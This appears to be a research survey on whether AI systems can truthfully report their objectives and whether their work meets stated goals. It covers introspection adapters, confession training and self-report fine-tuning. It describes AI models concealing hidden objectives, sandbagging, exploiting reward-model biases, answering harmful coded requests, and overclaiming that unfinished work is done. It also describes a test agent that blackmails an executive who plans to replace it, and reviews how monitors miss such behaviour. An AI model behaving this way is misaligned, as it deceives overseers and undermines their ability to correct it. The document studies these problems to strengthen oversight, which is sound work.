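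*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion than Singh and colleagues. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies and acquire it through ordinary training, without being taught it explicitly. But performance doesn't carry over easily from one model or task to another, so an overseer would have to verify that each model has this access when answering questions about its objectives.

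### Which of its thoughts can a model put into words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines access from inside the network. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it doesn't say it now. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, then calculated

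word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where h is the layer's activations and norm rescales the result. W converts final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates what the model is generally ready to say from what it is about to say in one particular context.

The lens gives a short list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers conclude that language models have a small set of representations that they can report, control and reason with, alongside much more processing that they can't report. Without these representations, a model still writes fluently but does poorly at complex reasoning.

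The division should help with detecting objectives that a system deliberately plans around, since complex planning would probably need the reportable representations. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the lens found "reward" and "bias". In another that tended to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". But even an honest model might be unable to report an objective made up of automatic habits. The lens can also miss concepts that take more than one token to express, and most objectives take more than one word.

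Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the reportable representations also affect behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without being interrupted, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is encouraging because a report is much more useful if it draws on the same information the system acts on.

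### Training a model to admit mistakes

A model that can identify its objective may still lie about it. Li and colleagues tried to make models more truthful with *self-report fine-tuning*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and gave each one a correct and an incorrect answer, which made 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the assistant answers the question and the user asks if the answer was true. The assistant always replies honestly, admitting any mistake. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on both the answers and the admissions.

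They tested the result on four long tasks, two of them from SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests that Colognese helped to create. Each task gave the model an open objective and a hidden one:

| Open objective | Hidden objective |
|---|---|
| Book flights and a restaurant for conference visitors | Use only American Airlines, although it costs far more |
| Organise a day trip to a national park | Keep sharing the user's location with an outside email address |
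| Teach the user about a new topic | Get the user's email address |
| Teach the user about a new topic | Get the user to receive a suspicious link |

The hidden objective was in the model's instructions, along with an order to keep it confidential. After the task, an interrogator asked the model if it had a hidden objective. Li and colleagues scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

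where precision is the share of confessions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model confessed to. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed, so its recall and F1 were both 0. After fine-tuning, the average F1 was 0.98, and at most 1% of the models without a hidden objective falsely confessed to one.

The interrogator also asked what the hidden objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. When they gave the model an innocent cover story to use if suspected, the results stayed the same on three of the four tasks.

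These results are striking for so little training on trivial mistakes, but they test whether the model is truthful, not whether it can access objectives it has learned. The objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to objectives a model learns in training.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. The fine-tuned model answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected hidden objectives nearly as well as before, though it recovered fewer details and was more vulnerable to cover stories. A model that can report another model's objective this well is mostly inferring it from the transcript.

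The confessions also describe what the model was told to do, whether or not it did it. The model is therefore reporting a goal that was stated to it but hidden from the user, and this goal may differ from its own objective. After the training, the model still completed the hidden goals about as often as before, and it confessed when asked.

Part of the effect might come from disobedience, since confessing meant breaking an order. The fine-tuned model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

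### Why the mistakes matter

Training a model to give honest answers doesn't help much if it would have given them anyway. Li and colleagues showed this by training a model only on the admissions, keeping the incorrect answers in the conversations but not training the model to produce them. The resulting model revealed no details of the hidden objective on any of the four tasks, and its ability to detect a hidden objective fell sharply on two of them.

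The likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 was already almost perfectly honest about simple factual mistakes. In a separate check, training it to give false answers, without also training it to admit them, reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The full method therefore makes the model less honest in one respect, then corrects this by training it on admissions, and the correction spreads to other situations.

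Whether an admission counts as honest in this training depends mainly on what the model believes. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. The benefit mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's beliefs, and much of it returned when they matched its mistaken beliefs. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned to say what it believed, and not just to say "my answer was false" more often.

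In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested honesty training on a wider range of lies. They used five settings in which Claude models lied, including one in which a model obeyed encrypted instructions and then denied knowing about them. They did not train the models on examples from these settings, because an overseer asking about a real hidden goal would not know the right answers. The best method trained the models to respond honestly to requests that encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

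Only one of the five settings concerned a learned objective. In that setting, Wang and colleagues asked Anthropic's original reward-model sycophant open-ended questions about its goals. The average across the five settings doesn't show how much this model improved, because it could combine a large gain on encrypted instructions with a small one on objectives. Even at 65% honesty, more than a third of the answers were dishonest.

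An overseer also needs to know which answers to believe. Wang and colleagues' simplest method, asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true, scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best method reached only 0.88. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only given a suitable prompt, and larger prompted models often beat them.

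### Asking the right question

The wording of a question can decide whether an honest model reveals its objective. Li and colleagues got the worst results from asking models whether they were causing harm, partly because some of the hidden objectives weren't obviously harmful. A model that secretly prefers an expensive airline, for example, could truthfully deny causing harm. They also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe".

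The order of the questions mattered too. The best interrogations began with a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret objective, followed by requests for more and more detail. Once the model had admitted to having an objective, it tended to keep talking about it. If the interrogator started by asking what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer.

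Asking a model about its objective works only if the overseer and the model use "objective" in the same way. A model trained to exploit dozens of quirks in reward models might not classify any of its habits as secret, or as an objective. If one of those habits were putting chocolate in every recipe, the model could still honestly deny having a secret objective.

### How introspection adapters work

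Shenoy and colleagues tried to improve access and truthfulness together by training models to describe what they had learned. An *introspection adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to many versions of a model. It makes each version describe its own behaviour. To make one, Shenoy and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They started with a base model, M (Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments), and fine-tuned many copies of it, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, another added errors when asked to fix spelling, and a third played down fire risks.
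2. For each copy, they paired general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, with a first-person description of its behaviour.
3. They trained a single adapter to make every copy give its own description.
4. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

In the third step, the adapter A minimises

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

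where x is a question, y is the correct description, and Δᵢ is the change in weights that gave copy i its behaviour. The average runs over all the copies and questions. If a copy gives the correct description a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.69 to the sum being averaged, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Only A changes during this training.

Sharing the adapter is essential because it prevents the adapter from succeeding by memorising one answer. Every copy uses the same A and can receive the same question, but the correct answers differ, so the adapter has to make its answer depend on Δᵢ, the only thing that differs between copies. Shenoy and colleagues also removed clues that would have made the task too easy. For example, if a copy was supposed to follow a simple rule, they rewrote its training examples so that none mentioned the rule.

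For the last step, they set aside a tenth of the behaviours and had the adapter describe the copies with those behaviours. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs in which the better description scored at least 7 and the worse one at least two points lower, and added pairs that set the true description against one of an unrelated behaviour. They used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the better description relative to the worse one. This improved the adapter's accuracy, probably by making it less likely to invent things.

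A very small, simpler adapter on only one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already have the information in a usable form and need only light training to express it. Larger models also benefited more. With an adapter, accuracy on held-out copies rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while every size stayed below 10% without one. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense.

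### Results on hidden behaviours

On AuditBench, the investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but their comparison uses an earlier version of the benchmark. In the latest version, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best alternative tool, which needs no access to a model's internals. With 16 runs on each of 56 models, a one-point difference could easily be chance, so the two tools perform roughly equally well. The adapter does, however, produce at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models.

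A stronger result came from nine models that Shenoy and colleagues trained to answer harmful requests if both the request and the answer were in a secret code. A developer reading the training data might have noticed nothing wrong. With the adapter, a summarising program that could make five guesses identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's training had included no coded text. The models reported that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code.

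Results were less clear for two models from a UK AI Security Institute study of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. But these answers usually described the wrong kind, such as getting questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password. This description closely resembled examples from the adapter's training.

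### The sycophant's missing aim

Shenoy and colleagues also attached an adapter to the open-weight replica of the reward-model sycophant, whose many habits serve one hidden objective. They then asked the replica 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. It had picked up one of the 16 without any direct training to exploit it. But its answers never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models.

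This is a serious limitation for objective detection. An overseer who learns that a model adds chocolate to recipes and recommends films can correct those habits, but can't predict what the model will do when it learns about a new flaw in reward models without knowing what the habits are for. A clever investigator might guess the aim from the adapter's list of habits, but the list itself would not include it.

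Each of the four conditions offers a possible explanation:

- *Existence*: the model may have no general aim to report, only habits it learned from documents. Its exploitation of biases that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting, and the internal feature that links its habits, count against this.
- *Access*: the information may exist in a form that the adapter can't use. The appearance of "reward" and "bias" in Gurnee and colleagues' lens suggests that a model of this kind can represent the aim in words, though they may not have studied the same version.
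- *Question*: the adapter may have learned to treat every question as a request for a single behaviour, because every copy in its training had one behaviour to report.
- *Truthfulness*: the training in concealment specifically targeted answers that revealed the objective, so the adapter may have overcome the model's reluctance to mention its habits but not its aim.

The question explanation seems the most likely, because it follows from how Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter. Some of the descriptions included a purpose, such as playing down fire risks to cause harm, but none gave a purpose shared by dozens of habits. Researchers could test this explanation by training another adapter on models whose varied habits serve a common aim, with that aim as the correct answer. If the new adapter still couldn't get the sycophantic model to name its aim, the problem would probably have another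 cause.

### Invented behaviours and old ones

Introspection adapters produce many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a model that had none of the behaviours the adapter had learned to report, the model still tended to report one of them. This was especially common with the base model.

The figures for sandbagging illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags. If a model makes a single claim of sandbagging, and the rates above apply, the probability that it really does is

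(0.33 × 0.01) / (0.33 × 0.01 + 0.158 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

An overseer could ask many questions and measure how often the model makes the claim, but would need to know how that rate varies among harmless models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless versions of Llama 70B for comparison. They also warn that the two sandbagging models may resemble the adapter's sandbagging examples in some other way.

The examples used to train the adapter also affect its reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included models trained to play harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. More specific questions may help. An adapter trained partly on yes-or-no questions was right over 90% of the time about whether a model had a particular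 behaviour, but an overseer has to think of the behaviour before asking about it.

Adapters also work less well on behaviours the model already had when the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models and used each as the base model for a new adapter. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other hard-coded test cases. The adapter was not trained to report either behaviour. With it attached, the models described their behaviour correctly in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, the rate was 0%.

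The adapter learns mainly to describe how a copy differs from the base model, so it's surprising that it can report anything already in the base model. This focus on differences is a weakness if an overseer is worried about an objective that formed during a model's main training, because every copy would share that objective. The experiment may also overstate how well the adapter works, since implanted behaviours are probably easier to describe than ones that develop gradually.

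### Changes that nobody implanted

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developer didn't intend. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations and unknowingly make it more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to report such changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models, built for a wide variety of purposes, from Hugging Face and tested them and their base models on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories.

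A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help. The change in a category was

change = (fine-tuned model's average score) − (base model's average score)

Yoshida and colleagues counted a model as riskier if its score rose by at least 0.08, safer if it fell by at least 0.08, and unchanged otherwise. They trained an introspection adapter to give these labels when asked how a model's safety had changed. They also designed a *delta-aware* adapter, which processes the base model's activations separately from the changes that fine-tuning makes to them.

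They tested both adapters on models that the adapters had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for categories that were in the adapters' training and for categories that weren't:

| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, with no adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
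| Always give the most common label | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models' reports were worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter did best in every column, but for Gemma 3 in new categories it was less than one point better than always giving the same label. (A method that always gives the same label would be useless in practice, since it could never single out the riskier models.)

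The probe is an important comparison because it doesn't rely on the model's own report. When the models were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe beat the new adapter on average. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the labels alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-report. Their adapters can also describe what changed, which a probe can't do. Another language model rated these descriptions well above those from models without an adapter.

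This is a more realistic test than reporting implanted quirks, but it still tests whether a model can report its behaviour rather than its objectives. A model that has become more willing to help with fraud may have a new aim, or its habit of refusing may have weakened. The correct answers also came from behavioural tests. If a model recognised those tests and behaved well in them, the adapter would learn to report that good behaviour as the model's real behaviour.

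## Can a system report whether its output satisfies a goal?

An overseer can also ask a system a narrower question, which is whether its output satisfies a stated goal. This ought to be easier to answer than a question about the system's objective, since someone has written the goal down and the output is there to inspect. A useful answer still requires three things:

- *Checkable conditions*: someone can break the goal into conditions that an output clearly meets or fails.
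- *Ability to check*: the system can find out whether its output meets them.
- *A reason to report failure*: the system does not do better by claiming success.

If a developer asks for a bug fix, for instance, the conditions might be that the error no longer occurs, that the existing tests pass, and that the agent did not change those tests. An agent can check all three by running the program and reviewing its own actions. But it has little reason to report a failure if its training rewarded reports that sounded successful.

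### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of the 435 work reports sampled, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's own records. The paper also analyses 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. One agent said it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

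*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, in which 12 models were asked to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A program checked whether at least one line from each file had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The rates may be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

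More capable agents don't necessarily give better reports. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. But the stronger agent never declared failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times. The stronger agent claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed (90%), and the weaker one on 118 of 248 (48%). *CURA* attributes the difference to capability, which seems premature, since two separately trained agents can differ in many other ways.

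An agent can falsely report success without lying. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines agents that sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and their behaviour didn't show which. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six text-based agents in that study ended 99–100% of the altered tasks by declaring completion, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents almost always declared completion, an overseer could learn almost nothing from the declaration about whether a task had succeeded.

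### When checking is easier than doing the work

Suppose a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. Writing it is awkward because every sentence has to make sense and have exactly the right number of words, but checking it only requires counting. Showing that the letter fails is easier still, because one sentence of the wrong length is enough, whereas confirming success requires counting the words in every sentence.

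Some conditions on a long research plan are easy to check, such as whether it includes a budget. The important condition, that carrying out the plan would answer the research question, is harder to check. A reviewer has to anticipate noisy measurements, rival explanations and failed experiments, which is much of what made the plan hard to write. The only conclusive check may be to carry out the plan, which could take two years.

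In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt expects misleading work to persist on tasks of this kind, where experts disagree, programs can't check the result, and verifying the work may not be much easier than doing it. He mostly describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often skipped parts of large tasks and presented the work as finished. When he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically replied at once that they hadn't. Asking directly is therefore an easy way to find skipped steps, but it is less useful for finding a subtle flaw in a research plan, because a model can't report a flaw it doesn't recognize.

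### How confessions work

OpenAI has trained a model to answer this kind of question in a fixed form. After the model answers a user, a further instruction asks it for a *confession*, a second output about the first. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a confession contains:

1. a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied;
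2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
3. a list of any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

The "objectives" on this list are stated goals, not the model's own objective.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score affects only the confession, so nothing the model admits can lower the reward for its original answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep the proceeds of the crime.

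A model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, but they don't claim that the second judge is harder to fool.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes with probability 0.1, while a trick fools the judge with probability 0.5. If passing earns a reward of 1, the honest attempt is worth 0.1 on average and the trick is worth 0.5, so training favours the trick. Now the model has to confess. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and b the probability that it believes a false denial. Admitting the trick earns more whenever

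v > b

The model may be able to point to the exact line of code that fools the tests. If that convinces the judge 90% of the time, and the judge believes false denials half the time, an admission has an expected reward of 0.9 and a denial 0.5, no matter how hard the original task was. Barak and colleagues add that the most flagrant cheating should be the easiest to confess, because the model has the clearest evidence of it.

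The argument works less well if the model doesn't know whether it failed. Suppose it thinks that its answer failed with probability q. Suppose also that the judge accepts a true claim of success 90% of the time, and a mistaken admission of failure 10% of the time. The two reports are then worth

admitting failure: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

claiming success: 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q)

and admitting failure pays only if q is above 2/3. If the model thinks there is a 40% chance that it failed, it expects 0.42 from an admission and 0.74 from a claim of success. The confession's list of uncertainties gives it a third option, which should help if the judge rewards using it.

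OpenAI found that almost all failed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The method is therefore weakest when the system does not know it failed, as with the agent that thought it had fixed the database. For a research plan, the judge may also be unable to confirm a flaw that the model admits, so v might be barely higher than b.

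### The word-count experiment

To test the argument, OpenAI used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. In one letter, at least in OpenAI's translation, the first sentence ends with "(12)" but has 11 words, the next ends with "(18)" but has 19, and another ends with "(12)" but has 20.

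As training continued, the judge became worse at noticing answers that broke the rules, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. In its confession about the letter, for instance, the model reported that it had described a new sport as the user asked but had got the sentence lengths wrong.

Barak and colleagues' argument implies this result, but this kind of task is also the most favourable to their argument, since the model can prove its failure by pointing to one sentence. The experiment provides little evidence about confessions on tasks like the research plan.

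### Before and after training

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those (0.044 ÷ 0.2).

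Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge sorted the confessions into five groups, according to whether the model:

- said that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective;
- mentioned the behaviour without calling it a failure;
- said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred;
- did not mention the behaviour;
- denied the behaviour.

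Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model seldom made a false admission. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to report a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Its confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They put "false negatives" in quotation marks when describing these cases, but the omission matters a great deal to an overseer, because it leaves out what the model was trying to achieve.

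Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession's fixed form may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal such problems, but confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning. In an early comparison, automated monitors often did worse with confessions than with written reasoning. However, many of those tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to report.

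### Honesty or thoroughness?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran Wang and colleagues' study of honesty training, questioned whether confession training had made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. Honesty training seems to help only if the model would otherwise have lied, as with self-report fine-tuning. But GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, and OpenAI had not designed the tests to make it lie in its confessions.

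OpenAI had found no intentional omissions in the trained model's failed confessions. Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, and Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the team had now done it and found none there either. If the model wasn't deliberately hiding anything before training, it's hard to see how training could have stopped it from doing so.

Marks at first suspected that the model had merely learned what the confession judge scored highly. Wu pointed out that the judge in training scored a confession's general accuracy, while the judge in the tests checked whether it described one particular misbehaviour. Marks withdrew the suggestion and proposed that training had made the confessions more thorough. Wu thought this might be true, but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest. He had noticed that the training judge tended to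 give longer confessions higher scores, and that false admissions rose slightly in some tests. Both would make sense if the trained model simply mentioned more possible failures.

Boaz Barak agreed that the tests weren't designed to provoke dishonest confessions, but he was cautiously optimistic about giving models a separate channel for honest reports. Wu also replied by pointing to the word-count experiment, where the model had learned to trick the judge without anyone training it to lie, and had confessed anyway. He also argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest.

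Barak and Marks disagreed about what would have happened in that experiment without confession training. Barak expected the confessions' accuracy to stay flat, while Marks thought it might even improve as the model learned to cheat. OpenAI had not run the comparison.

Marks makes the stronger argument about the existing evidence. More thorough confessions are still valuable, because an agent can easily overlook a failure it isn't trying to hide. But an overseer worried about a hidden objective needs to know what a model does when it is trying to leave something out, and these tests contained no such cases. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving models a block reserved for honest statements. The models lied in that block about the same things they lied about elsewhere, and training them to use it worked no better than training them to be more honest in general.

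*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles more completely by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that stays off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behavior for better or worse, so the overseer still has to act on the report.

### Flagging misbehaviour as it happens

A confession comes after the work is finished. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to report misbehavior as it happened, by calling a tool named report_scheming(). They recorded agents in 45 artificial environments where the instructions included a hidden side task. They edited the recordings so that the agent also called the tool whenever it took an action that served the side task, and fine-tuned the agents on about 400 pairs of contrasting examples.

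They measured how often an agent completed a hidden task without detection:

P(success) × P(undetected, given success)

In 15 new environments, the training reduced this from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never raised the alarm during harmless work.

Lee and colleagues compared the agents' self-reports with a separate GPT-4.1 monitor, calibrated to wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs. The monitor missed 38–46% of the hidden tasks that the agents reported. Self-reports had the clearest advantage when each action looked normal, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights from a favoured airline. The monitor did as well or better when a single action, such as downloading malware, was suspicious.

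The training only adds a habit of using the tool, which Lee and colleagues think is easier than making the agents honest or changing their goals. As in the self-report experiments on hidden objectives, though, the side tasks were written in the agents' instructions, so the agents did not have to discover anything about themselves.

Another test partly addresses this. The agent managed a company's email with the goal of serving American interests, and discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. It could blackmail him or leak confidential information, but nobody told it to. The trained agent still reported itself in these situations, and more training examples made undetected misbehaviour rarer. This is better evidence, but blackmail is easy to recognise as misbehaviour. An agent that skips half the files in a review might never think of that as scheming, and so might not report it.

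### From self-critique to self-verification

Before confessions, researchers trained models to criticise their own work. Like debate between AI systems, this was meant to help people judge answers they couldn't easily check alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to write critiques of the summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find.

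Saunders and colleagues also compared whether a model could tell that an answer was flawed with whether it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, which suggests that even large models knew of flaws that they didn't put into words. To measure what a model "knew", they asked it whether an answer contained flaws and calculated

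score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities it gave to the two replies. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation to measure a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. It adds together the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", and does the same for "False". If the first group has a total probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. An overseer can learn more from this number than from a plain "yes", since a model that thinks there is a 40% chance it failed might otherwise just claim success.

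*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. They also learned to judge other models' solutions, so they seem to have learned a general checking skill rather than something specific to themselves.

### Judges that favour their own work

A model may be a poor judge of its own work even when the conditions are completely clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used conditions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code has to pass. They then asked language models to judge whether answers met the conditions, and calculated

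ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes) / (average share for unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to itself and to others. On coding tasks, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS 120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias wasn't universal. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.83, and on simple writing instructions most ratios were only slightly above 1.

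Despite GPT-5's ratio, 97% of its verdicts on coding tasks were right. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20 and could still be very accurate on average. But a model that reports on its own work is making the kind of judgement where those errors are most common.

"Favouring" may be a misleading word for this, because a model that misreads a specification when writing code will probably misread it the same way when checking the code. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, which is hard to explain if they were deliberately favouring their own answers.

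The finding raises a doubt about confessions, because the same model writes both the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because when the model confesses it can draw on the activations from its original work, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps. Using the same model probably makes it easier to report a shortcut the model knowingly took, but harder to notice something it misunderstood.

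Other models can do some of the checking. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a panel of five judges from different model families was less biased than its members, but still biased. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a work report with the record of what the agent did. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. That was about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The better checker had a list of ways reports tend to go wrong. Redwood Research similarly observes that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them what kind to look for.

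### Holding back part of the goal

Some outputs meet every condition a system was given, but in a way nobody wanted. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes a way to catch these. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people or systems optimize for it. The proposal borrows an idea from machine learning, where developers hold back some data during training to check that a model hasn't merely memorised the rest.

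An overseer would describe the goal in more detail than necessary, give the system only part of the description, and use the rest as a test. For example, the system's goal might be that the user has hot coffee on their desk in five minutes. The overseer could hold back conditions such as these:

- There are no loud noises in the house.
- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- Everyone nearby spends about as much money as usual.
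- The system uses the kettle in the kitchen.

An ordinary plan for making coffee would satisfy all of them without being designed to. A plan to rob a café would probably fail at least one, and the overseer would then know to reject the plan and rewrite the goal. SpecBench's hidden tests use the same principle.

The overseer has to resist adjusting the goal until a plan passes. Suppose a bad plan has a 70% chance of satisfying each of five held-back conditions, independently of the others. It passes all five with probability

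0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

which makes the test fairly useful. But if the overseer keeps rewriting the goal and gets ten different bad plans, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 84%.

A more serious flaw, which the proposal acknowledges, is that the system may realise that the overseer will check its plan against further conditions. It could then treat the check as another obstacle and try to guess the conditions. To prevent this, the proposal would give the system a conditional goal of making the coffee if the overseer described the goal correctly and shutting down otherwise. The system would then have a reason to keep the test honest, just as a patient wants an accurate medical result in order to decide what to do. As a further precaution, the overseer could make shutting down worth more to the system than making the coffee, so that any rigging of the test would favour shutting down.

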